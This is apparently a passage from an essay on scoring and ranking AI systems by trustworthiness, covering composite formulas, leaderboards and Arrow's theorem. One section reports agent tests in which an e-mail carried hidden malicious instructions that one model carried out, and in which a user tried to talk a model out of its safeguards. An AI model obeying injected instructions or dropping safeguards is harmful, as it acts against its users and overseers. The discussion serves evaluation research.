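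Automated judges add another uncertainty. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B marked many of the answers in aiXamine, although it was also one of the models under test. A second judge, Google's Gemma 3 27B, gave almost identical scores, with a correlation of 0.985, but it was also under test, and two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. Comparing a judge with people is a stronger check. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) describes checking a widely used kind of safety judge against human labels, human readers and three other automated judges.

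The models also go out of date quickly. The 2024 preference experiment used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and developers have replaced many of the models tested in aiXamine, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current products. The causes may well persist, since rewarding a larger model for agreement could still make it agree more with prejudice, but only new tests can confirm this.

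All of aiXamine's tests were in English, but fine-tuning can affect safety differently in different languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a small Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after brief training on harmless Portuguese text. Safety usually changed more in the training language than in English. A bank that adapted a chatbot for customers in Brazil and tested it only in English would probably underestimate the damage to safety.

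## Combining the properties into one score

A bank choosing a chatbot may have nine test results for each of a hundred models. A composite score makes the choice easier by combining each model's nine results into one number. Whoever builds the score has to choose indicators, put them on a common scale, set weights and pick a formula, and any of these steps can change which model ranks first.

### Choosing what to measure

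An indicator is a measurement that stands in for a property, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Indicators that are sensible individually can have odd effects when added together. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes several for AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. To measure consistency, researchers run each task several times, estimate the probability p that the agent succeeds, and calculate (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails gets 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while one that succeeds half the time gets 0. One indicator of robustness is the agent's accuracy when faults occur divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 90 to 80 per cent gets 0.89, while one that stays at 30 per cent gets 1.

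These definitions are useful because they keep reliability separate from ability. But a score based on these two indicators alone could rank an incapable agent above a capable one, so it would need a third indicator of whether the agent can do the task.

### Putting the results on one scale

The tests in aiXamine, the study of 121 language models, produce different kinds of numbers, so Deniz and colleagues convert them all to a scale on which higher is better. Most results are already percentages of correct answers. One fairness test measures how strongly a model's predictions are associated with attributes such as gender, using a statistic V that runs from 0 (no association) to 1, so the score is 1 − V. One privacy test measures the correlation r between the model's judgements and people's. Since r runs from −1 to 1, the score is (r + 1)/2.

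A model whose privacy judgements are unrelated to people's therefore gets 50 out of 100 on that test, whereas one that reveals every e-mail address gets 0 on another. It is far from obvious that a score of 50 means the same on both tests. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes the question of whether equal differences on two scales represent equal improvements from the question of whether a gain on one may make up for a failure on the other. Giving both scales the same end points does not answer either question.

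The scale also affects how much each property counts. Among aiXamine's 20 highest-scoring models, resistance to misuse ranges from 47.4 to 99.5, but robustness to unfamiliar styles ranges only from 82.4 to 91.6. In a plain average of nine scores, both properties have the same weight, but misuse resistance can separate two of these models by up to 5.8 points and robustness to unfamiliar styles by only 1.0.

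A common remedy is to give the worst model 0 and the best 100 on each property, and scale the others between them. Rescaling the top 20 models this way, while keeping the weights equal, changes which one ranks first. GPT-5 mini, which the study lists as GPT-5, leads Gemini 3 Flash by 81.8 to 80.6 on the original scale but trails it by 74.3 to 75.1 on the new one. However, rescaling makes every score depend on which models are in the comparison. Adding a model that scores far below the rest would push all the others closer together.

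### Setting the weights

Equal weights are the simplest choice, but choosing them is still a judgement about importance, and their effect depends on how finely the properties are divided. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.928 between two of its six indicators, and warns that giving them similar weights would largely count one signal twice. It also offers different weights for different uses. One indicator counts for 50 per cent when accuracy has priority and 20 per cent when efficiency does.

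Another approach derives the weights from data. In the analytic hierarchy process, people normally judge how many times more important one criterion is than another, for every pair, and the weights are calculated from their answers. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) instead calculates these ratios from how well each criterion separates the items under comparison. This removes the need to question anyone, but the weights then reflect how much the items differ on a criterion rather than how important it is. If every chatbot leaked customers' data equally often, privacy would get little weight, even though the bank had good reason to care about it.

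### Choosing a formula

Let s₁, …, sₙ be a system's scores from 0 to 100, and w₁, …, wₙ the weights, which add up to 1. Four formulas are common:

- Weighted mean: w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ. A loss on one property can always be made good by a gain on another, at a fixed rate of exchange.
- Weighted geometric mean: s₁^w₁ × … × sₙ^wₙ. With equal weights, halving one score cancels out doubling another, so compensation becomes harder as a score gets lower, and impossible at 0.
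- Minimum: the lowest of s₁, …, sₙ. It allows no compensation.
- Capped sum: the weighted mean, unless a critical score falls to a set level or below, in which case the total cannot exceed a cap. It allows full compensation above that level and very little below it.

Suppose a system scores 90 on three of four equally weighted properties. The next table shows its total for different scores on the fourth. The total is capped at 30 when the fourth score is below 30.

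| Fourth score | Weighted mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Capped sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 45 | 78.8 | 75.7 | 45 | 78.8 |
| 20 | 72.5 | 61.8 | 20 | 30 |
| 0 | 67.5 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison and chooses the geometric mean. The weighted mean stays at about 0.68 out of 1 even when one component is zero, while the minimum lets a single badly calibrated component determine the result. The geometric mean falls between the two, but stays close to the weighted mean until a score gets quite low. In the table, halving the fourth score lowers the geometric mean by only 3 points more than it lowers the weighted mean.

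Another weakness of the minimum is that random test error tends to lower it. If a model's true score is 75 on all nine properties and each test has a typical error of 2 points, its lowest result will be about 72 on average. Adding more tests would lower the minimum further, even if the model stayed the same.

### One leaderboard, several winners

These are the results for seven of the models evaluated in aiXamine. The lowest scores and the means come from the study, and the geometric means are calculated from its nine scores for each model.

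| Model | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 81.8 | 81.3 | 68.8 (fairness) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.6 | 80.0 | 65.1 (privacy) |
| Gemma4-31B | 80.0 | 79.6 | 69.6 (privacy) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 61.6 (altered wording) |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 78.9 | 78.4 | 70.1 (altered wording) |
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 (misuse) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.3 | 75.1 | 48.4 (privacy) |

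GPT-5 mini has the highest mean, but Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B has the highest minimum score and is the only one of the top 20 models to reach 70 on every property. A bank that wanted no serious weakness might prefer it even though its mean is 3 points lower. But its lowest score is only 1.3 points above GPT-5 mini's. If the bank required 68 on every property instead of 70, GPT-5 mini and Gemma4-31B would also pass, and GPT-5 mini would have the highest mean of the three. No model would pass at 71.

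The geometric mean hardly changes anything because none of these scores is close to zero. It does separate the two models that tie at 80.0, placing the one with more even scores slightly higher. The study last tested the commercial models in November and December 2025, so the table does not cover the newest ones and is a better guide to how the formulas behave than to which model a bank should use now.

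Deniz and colleagues also tried other weights. They wrote six profiles for different users, such as a hospital that cares most about hallucination, privacy and safety, and ranked the 15 models with the highest means under each profile.

| Profile | First place | Rank of GPT-4o | Rank of Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | GPT-5 mini | 7 | 9 |
| Healthcare | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 15 |
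| Code assistant | GPT-5 mini | 14 | 5 |
| Customer chatbot | Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 11 |
| Content moderation | GPT-5 mini | 12 | 6 |
| Open research | GPT-4o | 1 | 15 |

On average, 27 per cent of model pairs changed order between profiles. Some of these reversals mean little because the scores are so close. Under equal weights, only 1.3 points separate the models in 9th and 15th place, so a small change in the weights can reorder them. Other reversals are substantial. GPT-4o leads Qwen3.5-27B by 11.2 points in the research profile but trails it by 5.5 as a code assistant, because one is strong on privacy and the other on resistance to misuse.

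The researchers chose the six profiles themselves, so they also checked the result with 10,000 random sets of weights, drawn so that every possible set was equally likely. One of the four models with the highest means came first in 82 per cent of the draws, and eight models came first at least once. Across all the models in the study, about 11 per cent of pairs were in a different order from the equal-weight ranking. This is lower than the 27 per cent for the top 15, as expected, because the full set includes many weak models that lose under almost any weights. The score is therefore reasonably good at sorting models into broad tiers but poor at picking a winner within the top tier.

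### Comparing models without fixed weights

When people can't agree on weights, they can use a Pareto comparison, which needs none. Model A beats model B only if A is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. Anyone who accepts the indicators should accept this result, whatever weights they prefer. But the method seldom picks a winner between two models. Of aiXamine's top 20 models, it eliminates only the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, because with nine properties almost every model is better than any given rival at something.

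Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, ran into the same problem with two older sets of test results. The Pareto comparison left 7 of 8 models in one and 11 of 21 in the other. His alternative, preference sampling, works as follows:

1. Draw a random set of weights.
2. Calculate each model's weighted mean and record which model wins.
3. Repeat this many times. A model's score is the share of draws that it won.

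A score of 45 per cent then means that the model is the best choice for 45 per cent of the sampled preferences, whereas a mean of 81.8 has no such clear meaning. Users can also say roughly what they care about without naming exact weights. In the larger set of results, GPT-4 scored 45 per cent when all preferences were equally likely. When the average weight of privacy rose from 17 to 29 per cent, Llama 2 took the lead with 44 per cent, and at a weight of 67 per cent it scored over 99 per cent. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rankings are of little interest now, but the method works for any set of scores.

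The main weakness of this winner-takes-all method is that a model gets no credit for coming second, as Steinle acknowledges. Baidu's model ERNIE had the second-highest score under ordinary averaging but won none of the draws. Open Assistant came 17th of 21 under averaging but won 10 per cent of the draws, largely because of its fairness results. Steinle had also used the winner-takes-all rule to combine the tests within each property, which made the contrast with averaging sharper. A model's score also depends on which other models are included. Two similar, good models split the draws between them, as similar candidates split a vote, a kind of problem that Arrow's theorem addresses.

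About half of the models that survived the Pareto comparison never won a draw of weights, even after 100 million draws. A model can survive the comparison and still be unable to win under any weights. Suppose three models score 100 and 40, 40 and 100, and 60 and 60 on two properties. The third survives because neither of the others beats it on both properties. But its weighted mean is always 60, while the better of the other two always has at least 70, so it can never win. It is still the only one that a bank should consider if it needs at least 50 on each property. Steinle was therefore mistaken to expect every surviving model to win eventually, and to conclude that those that never win should not count as trustworthy.

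### Letting the properties interact

A weighted mean treats each property's contribution as independent of the others, which is a poor description of how they work. Confiance.ai, a research programme backed by the French government, tried to take account of this in a method for safety-critical systems such as those in aircraft and cars. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, describe four steps:

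1. Arrange the properties in a tree. Its main branches are technology, interaction with users, ethics, and outside bodies such as auditors and certifiers.
2. Choose a numerical measure for each property at the ends of the branches.
3. Convert each measure to a scale from 0 (the property is completely absent) to 1 (the requirement is completely satisfied).
4. Combine the results so as to reflect the trade-offs that the people concerned are willing to make.

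For the third step they recommend MACBETH, which builds a scale from people's judgements of how much more attractive one level is than another. The scale can therefore give equal improvements different values. Raising a credit model's accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent may be worth nothing to a bank that would use neither model, while going from 80 to 90 per cent may be worth a great deal.

For the fourth step they suggest the Choquet integral, which gives a value to every combination of properties as well as to each property alone. Suppose a bank thinks that robustness alone is worth 0.3, security alone is worth 0.3, and the two together are worth 1, since a model that lacks either will soon fail. A model scores 0.9 for robustness and 0.5 for security. It has both properties up to 0.5, which counts in full, and only robustness for the remaining 0.4, which is multiplied by 0.3. The total is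 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.62, whereas an equally weighted average would be 0.70. If the two properties largely overlapped, so that either alone was worth 0.8, the total would be 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82.

This handles both double counting and mutual dependence, so in principle it is the best of the formulas. But for nine properties, someone has to supply a value for each of 510 combinations to use the full Choquet integral, compared with nine weights for a weighted mean. A bank is unlikely to have stable opinions about so many combinations. In 2023 Mattioli and colleagues described the fourth step as work in progress. Their example of a finished assessment was a radar chart, which leaves the weighing to the reader.

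### Capping the score after a critical failure

A much simpler method is to cap the total score when certain properties score too low. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a project for India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, scores ten features of an AI agent's work from 0 to 100. The weights range from 0.06 for keeping to the expected sequence of steps to 0.15 for following the user's instructions intact and for getting correct results from tools. Security has a weight of 0.08, so an agent that scored 0 on security and 100 on everything else would have a weighted mean of 92. *AgentAudit* therefore caps the total at 30 if security, faithfulness to the tools' output, or adherence to the expected steps scores 29.9 or less.

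They tested five models on nine tasks, with one attempt at each. GPT-5's score was capped on two tasks, one where an e-mail contained hidden malicious instructions and one where a user tried to persuade it to drop its safeguards. It scored between 90 and 99 on the other seven. Its overall score, the mean of all nine, is 80.6. The cap therefore limits compensation within a task, but in the final average the seven good results still make up for the two critical failures.

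The cap also makes the overall score drop sharply at the threshold. An agent with perfect marks elsewhere gets 94.4 if its security score is 30.1 but 30 if it is 29.9, although a single attempt would not be enough to tell the two agents apart. The cap also applies only to the listed features. An agent that scores 0 for the quality of its safety reasoning, which has a weight of 0.10 and no cap, can still reach 90.

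More worryingly, the scores sometimes contradict the framework's description of what happened. On the e-mail task, the framework classed Claude Sonnet 5 as having understood the malicious instruction and carried it out, but gave the model 91 points. It classed GPT-5 as safe only because GPT-5 had failed to understand the task, and gave it 30. At least one of these verdicts must be wrong, or the score leaves out what matters most. Claude Sonnet 5 also marked every answer, and it came first with 95.1. Nag and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they have yet to calibrate the weights.

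*Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that takes a weighted mean of all the scores and caps it at the lowest critical score. Because the cap moves with that score, the total doesn't jump suddenly at a threshold. An agent whose lowest critical score is 29.9 gets at most 29.9, and one whose lowest is 30.1 gets at most 30.1. Which scores are critical can also depend on the case. The score for reaching the expected final state normally has low priority, but it becomes critical if, for example, the agent completes a booking it should have refused.

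### Scoring a map of dependencies

Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, take a quite different approach. They draw a system as a network, in which arrows link requirements such as transparency to their parts, and those parts to the components of the system. Then they apply PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. Each node p gets the score

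PR(p) = (1 − α)/N + α × the sum of PR(q)/L(q) over all nodes q with an arrow to p

where N is the number of nodes, L(q) is the number of arrows leaving q, and α is usually 0.85. A node scores highly if many high-scoring nodes point to it. A variant called TrustRank starts from nodes that a person has declared trustworthy and passes their trust along the arrows.

The results depend heavily on the assessor's choices, although the aim is to make assessment less subjective. In a hypothetical system with three parts of transparency, PageRank put traceability first with 0.34, ahead of explainability with 0.19. With three particular components declared trustworthy, TrustRank put explainability first with 0.27, and traceability fell to 0.11. In another example, accuracy scored 0.18 or 0 depending on whether it had itself been declared trustworthy. The direction of the arrows also affects the scores,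 since nodes that arrows point to tend to score higher.

The calculation uses no test results from the system. The scores in each network also add up to 1, so they cannot show that one system is more trustworthy than another. If the developers improved every component, the scores would not change. Papademas and colleagues concede that structure alone cannot capture trustworthiness. A more modest use of their method is to find components that much of the system relies on but that have few links to anything an assessor has checked. Those are good places to start an inspection.

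### The case for scores

People who refuse to calculate a score still have to choose between systems, and their informal weighing may be worse. Steinle describes a team that presented its system for detecting computer intrusions as more dependable than existing ones. The system performed best, but several rivals were simpler, and the team had not tested the rivals' scalability. The claim holds only for someone who gives performance enough weight, and the team would have had to state that weight if it had used a formula.

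Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, makes the best argument for scores in regulation. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must have it assessed again after a substantial modification. Ferrario argues that if regulators watched every property separately, small dips would set off needless alarms. A rough calculation supports him. If each of nine properties has a 5 per cent chance of dipping below its limit by accident in a given month, and the dips are independent, 37 per cent of months will have at least one false alarm. Ferrario proposes a few broad levels of trustworthiness, similar to Euro NCAP's star ratings for car safety. Small changes within a level would have no consequences, and a drop to a lower level would prompt a new assessment.

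An average also obscures serious declines in individual properties. For example, privacy fell 21.7 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, but this took only 2.4 points off the mean. Levels would work better if a large fall in any one property were enough to lower the level. Ferrario's proposal allows this, because providers can use any formula they declare and justify.

Scores also attract attention. A newspaper can more easily report that a company's model has dropped from second to ninth place than report nine sets of test results. Charles and colleagues (2022) make this point about indices that rank countries in *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy*, noting that they help to focus political debate. They also quote the OECD's view that composite indicators will survive "despite their many deficiencies" because they are useful. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing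 Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide, sets out their pros and cons in its introduction.

### The case against scores

One objection is that a score presents a value judgement as a measurement. Ferrario gives the example of a company that sells two face-recognition systems for border control at airports. They are equally accurate, but one is faster, and the company charges much more for it because it scores higher on the company's own index of "system operational adequacy". The index includes speed, which makes no difference to passengers who have to queue anyway. A buyer who saw only the index would pay more for speed that is of no value to the airport.

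A company that combines these properties into one score would help buyers more by publishing the separate scores along with the weight it gives each property, rather than only the weights, as is usually suggested. Buyers could then apply their own weights, which takes seconds on a computer. Publishing only the weights mainly helps people who know enough to see what is wrong with them.

A more serious objection is that good results on some properties can hide a failure on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted mean of two or more properties can rank system A above system B even though A is worse on a critical property. For example, if nine properties have equal weights and A scores 0 for privacy and 100 on everything else, A averages 88.9 and ranks above B, which scores 85 on every property.

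Any score that takes account of other properties, including a weighted mean, can sometimes favour the system that is worse on the critical one. Even the minimum favours A if A scores 60 on both of two properties and B scores 70 on the critical one and 30 on the other. But only a weighted mean can favour A when A has no privacy at all.

This matters most when someone uses the score to decide whether a system may be used. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2025) averages three measures of a language model's reliability and treats a score of 0.8 or more as suitable for use "with minimal supervision". A model with perfect marks on two measures and 0.4 for robustness would qualify. The paper reports that the top and bottom models kept their order under two other sets of weights, but that doesn't justify the cut-off. *Position* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a mean of 0.79 suggests a competent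 system although its factual accuracy is only 0.41.

The harm may also fall on a few people. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a system can look trustworthy overall even when particular users or communities have no good reason to rely on it. If a chatbot works well for most customers but misunderstands those who speak a dialect, its average score may stay high, but that doesn't make it reliable for them.

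The financial study still proposes using a score, but only to rank the systems that an assessor has first found to meet their safety requirements. This answers the objection about masking, but the requirements then have to be justified. The approach also fits the aiXamine results with random weights, since a bank that has already ruled out unacceptable models loses less if the score leads it to choose the second best of the rest.

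Finally, companies can game a score. Under a weighted mean, a company can raise its score by fixing easy problems and leaving the hard ones alone. aiXamine's tests come from public datasets, so a developer could also train a model on them. Companies may submit their models privately or hide results later, which would let them test several versions and show only the best. Publishing nine separate scores would not prevent any of this, though using tests that developers have not seen would make it harder. A composite score also lets companies advertise whichever weights give them the best result. Four of the 15 models that Deniz and colleagues compared ranked first under at least one of the six profiles. A regulator or buyer can prevent companies from choosing weights this way by fixing them before anyone runs the tests.

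## Whether one correct overall ranking can exist

Fixing the weights in advance stops companies from choosing weights that favor their own models, but it does not make the weights right. Better weights could bring a score closer to the correct overall ranking of AI systems by trustworthiness only if such a ranking exists. Three arguments against its existence draw on the mathematics of voting, the nature of values, and the variety of people and tasks.

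### Arrow's theorem

Suppose a bank is comparing three credit models and knows only their order on each property.

| Place | Fairness | Transparency | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | C | B |
| Second | B | A | C |
| Third | C | B | A |

A simple rule is to prefer whichever model is better on most of the three properties. A is fairer and more transparent than B, B is fairer and safer than C, and C is more transparent and safer than A. The rule therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle instead of a ranking. Comparing two models and then the winner with the third doesn't solve this, because whoever sets the order of the comparisons determines the result. If the bank starts with A and B, it ends up with C. If it starts with B and C, it ends up with A, and if it starts with C and A, it ends up with B.

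The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes far beyond majority rule. He was writing about voters who rank policies or candidates. With properties in place of voters, his conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states them, become:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result whatever the rankings on the separate properties are.
- Ordering: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
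- Unanimity: a system that is better than another on every property ranks above it overall.
- No dictator: there is no property such that a system that is better on it always ranks higher overall.
- Independence: the overall order of two systems depends only on their order on each property, and not on how any third system compares with them.

If there are at least three systems, no rule meets all five conditions.

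The proof is short for two properties, such as fairness and safety, with no ties on either. Suppose A is fairer than B, B is safer than A, and the rule ranks A above or level with B. By independence, it must do so whenever A is fairer and B is safer. Now suppose the order is A, B, C on fairness and B, C, A on safety. B ranks above C overall because it is better on both properties, so A must also rank above C, even though C is safer. By independence again, A ranks above C whenever A is fairer and C is safer. Similar steps show that the fairer system ranks higher in every pair, including A and B, so A and B cannot be tied and fairness is a dictator. If the rule had ranked B above A at the start, safety would be the dictator.

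### Whether properties are like voters

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to how scientists choose between theories. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had held that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, and can reasonably weigh these criteria in many ways. Okasha treated each criterion as a voter with its own ranking of the theories, and found Arrow's conditions reasonable for criteria too. The theorem then seems to imply that scientists have no acceptable rule for combining the criteria, whereas Kuhn thought they had too many to choose from.

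Engineers face a similar problem when a design has to be light, strong and cheap. Scott and Antonsson concluded in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999) that the theorem has "only indirect application" to engineering design. Critics think it applies in full, and that a popular family of scoring methods avoids it only by starting from the designer's own view of which design is better overall. If they are right, such methods can help a bank apply its preferences consistently, but they cannot show that the resulting ranking is correct.

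One can also question the conditions, beginning with the unrestricted domain. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that the ranking a moral value gives to a set of options cannot change, as a voter's can. Michael Morreau made a similar point about theories: if one theory is simpler than another, it is necessarily simpler, so a rule does not have to cover the case where it is more complex. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, largely conceded this, but replied that the impossibility often still holds when a rule has to cover far fewer cases.

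The objection is weaker for AI systems. A credit model that is fairer than its rival in one country may be less fair in another, and a regulator who announces a rule before testing any models has to allow for many different results. In special cases, the results follow a pattern. Real chatbots differ in many ways, but suppose several differed only in how readily they refuse requests, and each property had an ideal level of caution, with performance getting steadily worse on either side of it. With an odd number of properties, majority comparison would then always give a ranking, as the economist Duncan Black proved in 1948.

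Someone who thinks safety always comes first will reject the ban on dictators and use the other properties only to break ties. This view is consistent, but a bank would have to prefer a model that scores 0.1 points higher on safety to one that protects privacy far better, even if the safety test is not accurate to 0.1 points. Okasha raises the same difficulty for scientists who always prefer the theory that best fits noisy data.

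Independence is the most disputed condition. The Borda count, a voting method that gives each option points for its place in every ranking, violates it. Suppose four models are ranked A, B, C, D on fairness and B, A, C, D on both privacy and safety, with four points for first place, three for second, and so on. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If C and D are then improved until both are fairer than B but still less fair than A, B comes last on fairness and its total falls to 9. A now wins, although neither A nor B has changed.

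The number of models that fall between A and B on fairness is an unreliable guide to the size of the gap, because it depends on which models happen to be on the market. Defenders of the method can argue that having both C and D in between suggests a wide gap, but if its size matters, the bank would do better to measure it.

Weakening the ordering condition gives a more useful result. The weaker condition still requires A to rank above C whenever A ranks above B and B above C, but it allows A to be level with B and B with C without A being level with C. Allan Gibbard showed that every rule that meets this condition and the others gives each member of some group of voters a veto. If every property has a veto, A ranks above B only when it is better on all of them, and the two are level whenever the properties disagree. This is close to the Pareto comparison, so even Arrow's argument allows a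 partial ranking.

### Sen's reply

The economist Amartya Sen replied to Arrow by attributing the impossibility to a lack of information. A ranking gives the order of two models on fairness but not the distance between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, using only rankings may be easier to justify for voting than for evaluation. The bank is evaluating when it compares credit models, and it usually has scores. The following scores fit the rankings in the cycle above.

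| Model | Fairness | Transparency | Safety | Sum | Sum with transparency out of 1,000 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 65 | 50 | 205 | 790 | 292,500 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 85 | 225 | 765 | 408,000 |
| C | 40 | 70 | 80 | 190 | 820 | 224,000 |

Adding the scores puts B first and removes the cycle. Ranking by the sum meets all of Arrow's conditions if independence is redefined to mean that the order of two models depends only on their own scores.

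However, having numbers is not enough. In the second sum, transparency is scored out of 1,000 instead of 100, and C wins. If nothing determines how a point of transparency compares with a point of fairness, neither sum is more correct than the other. Sen proved more generally that scores measuring the size of differences do not remove the impossibility unless they can also be compared between voters or, here, between properties.

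Scores in different units can still be combined if each scale has a natural zero and no negative values. A rule can then compare percentage changes, which Okasha notes is enough to avoid the impossibility. Multiplying the scores is one such rule. If transparency is marked out of 1,000 instead of 100, every product becomes ten times as large and B still ranks first.

But it is often unclear whether the natural zero is zero successes or zero failures. Suppose one chatbot refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests and answers 80 per cent of harmless ones, while another refuses 99 per cent and answers 79 per cent. The first chatbot ranks higher if we multiply the success rates, by 7,840 to 7,821. The second ranks higher if we multiply the failure rates, where lower is better, by 21 to 40. An increase from 98 to 99 per cent raises successes by about 1 per cent but halves the failures, and the test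 results do not determine which of these matters.

Whether the properties are comparable in Sen's sense therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. Two percentages are comparable as numbers, since 60 is less than 85 whatever they measure. Okasha makes clear that this technical comparability doesn't give anyone a reason to make the comparison. It is enough to escape the theorem, but it doesn't make a percentage point of explained refusals worth as much as a percentage point of protected records. The bank has to decide how much one is worth relative to the other, and would need a reason for its decision.

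Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that comparable scores are available in most cases. Some criteria only rank the options. He suggests that one non-arbitrary way to compare such a criterion with a numerical one is to reduce the numbers to a ranking too, but that brings back the original problem. Okasha agrees that Sen's solution works only in some cases. Of an AI system's properties, transparency probably fits Stegenga's description best. An auditor may be able to say that one bank's documentation is clearer than another's, but hardly that it is 15 per cent clearer.

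Grades are a compromise between rankings and scores. In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) uses the same set of grades for every criterion, such as Excellent, Very Good, Good, Fair and Poor. Nobody has to decide whether the step from Fair to Good is as large as the step from Good to Very Good. Infinitely many rules for combining the grades then satisfy conditions much like Arrow's. Boyer-Kassem favours Majority Judgment, which ranks options by their median grade, because it limits the effect of a mistaken grade.

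Ranking AI systems by their median grade would be risky. With equal weights, a model that is Excellent on fairness and transparency but Poor on safety has a median of Excellent, so it beats a model that is Good on all three. "Good" must also mean the same for privacy as for safety, just as numerical scores would have to be comparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a result closely related to Arrow's applies if voters may have very different standards for the same grade.

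Arrow's theorem therefore does not prove that an overall ranking is impossible, since a bank with comparable scores or grades has rules that work. But it has many such rules, and they can give different rankings. Okasha says that in science, escaping Arrow's problem this way leads back to Kuhn's problem of having many acceptable rules and no way to single out one as correct. To show that one ranking is correct, someone would have to justify one exchange rate between the properties.

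### Values without a common scale

Another argument is that no such exchange rate exists, however good the measurements are. Philosophers call values incommensurable if no common scale can measure them. The standard case for incommensurability is the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz made well known in the 1980s and Ruth Chang later developed. Suppose credit model P leaks very little about applicants but explains its refusals poorly, while model E explains them very well but leaks more.

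1. Neither P nor E is more trustworthy overall.
2. A new version, P+, is the same as P except that it leaks slightly less, so P+ is better than P.
3. P+ is still not better than E.
4. If P and E were equally trustworthy, anything better than P would also be better than E.

P and E are therefore not equal. Since neither is better, a ranking that allows only "better", "worse" and "equal" cannot correctly compare them.

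The fourth premise is hard to deny because it follows from what "equal" means, and the second is true as long as the change has no side effects, so critics concentrate on the other two. They can say that one model really is better and that people don't know which, just as most people cannot tell which of two similar jars holds more beans. If so, more information should settle the matter, but the difficulty does not seem to be a lack of facts. Even if the bank knew that over ten years P would expose 40 fewer applicants than E, while E would enable 900 more to understand why the bank had refused them, it might still be unable to say which is better, and one exposed applicant more or less would be unlikely to change that.

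Critics can also argue, and may well be right, that "more trustworthy" is vague, like "bald", and that P and E are a borderline case. If so, there is still no single correct ranking, because the phrase has several precise meanings that fit its use equally well, and P ranks first under some of them and E under others.

Raz concluded that the options in such cases are incomparable. Chang argues instead that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A model that leaks as much as E but explains almost nothing is clearly worse than P, and improving its explanations in tiny steps would eventually turn it into E. Chang thinks one tiny improvement in one property cannot make two comparable models incomparable. If so, P is comparable with every model in the series, including E. The argument's weakness is that it resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing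 one grain never seems to matter, yet eventually no heap is left.

It matters little to the regulator which view is right, because neither allows a complete ranking. Under both views, one model can still be clearly better than another when they differ greatly. For example, P is better than the model that explains almost nothing, even though privacy and explanation have no common scale.

People make such choices every day, for example between a well-paid job and an interesting one, and banks do buy credit models, but these choices do not prove that a correct ranking exists. Two banks could choose differently between P and E without either making a mistake, and a bank that picked E might have been just as happy with P.

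Choosing without a ranking requires some care. Suppose a bank uses P+, replaces it with E because E is no worse, and later replaces E with P for the same reason. Each step seems reasonable, but the bank ends up with a worse model than it started with. It can avoid this by keeping to its decision, or at least by remembering which models it has given up. The bank can do either without finding out whether P or E is better.

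Whether an incomplete ranking is a problem also depends on the decision. Boyer-Kassem points out that a scientist who has to choose one theory to pursue needs to rank the candidates, while a university can teach two and a funder can divide its money. Likewise, a bank that needs only one of two models has to choose between them, but a regulator can approve both.

### Rankings for a person and a task

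The remaining argument is that, on the three-place view of trustworthiness, a ranking that mentions neither a person nor a task is incomplete. Ferrario ties comparison to the task by allowing it only between systems with the same function. On his account, each system has a "trustworthiness profile", a set of requirements that it must meet in its intended use. It would then make no sense to ask whether a credit model is more trustworthy than a medical chatbot, because they have different functions.

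Because trustworthiness is relative to the person and the task, no single ranking of AI systems is correct for everyone and every use. There could still be one correct ranking for each person and task, as there is a correct shoe size for each foot. That ranking may also have gaps, where two systems can't be ranked against each other, but establishing this requires showing that values such as fairness and transparency are incommensurable.

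Ferrario assumes that the requirements in a profile can be combined into a single level. He treats two systems as identical for regulatory purposes if they have the same function, profile and level. If the level is an average, a model that scores 90 for accuracy and 70 for fairness could count as the same system as one with the scores reversed, provided both meet their stated requirements. An applicant from a minority would have good reason to distinguish between them, because one is fairer than the other.

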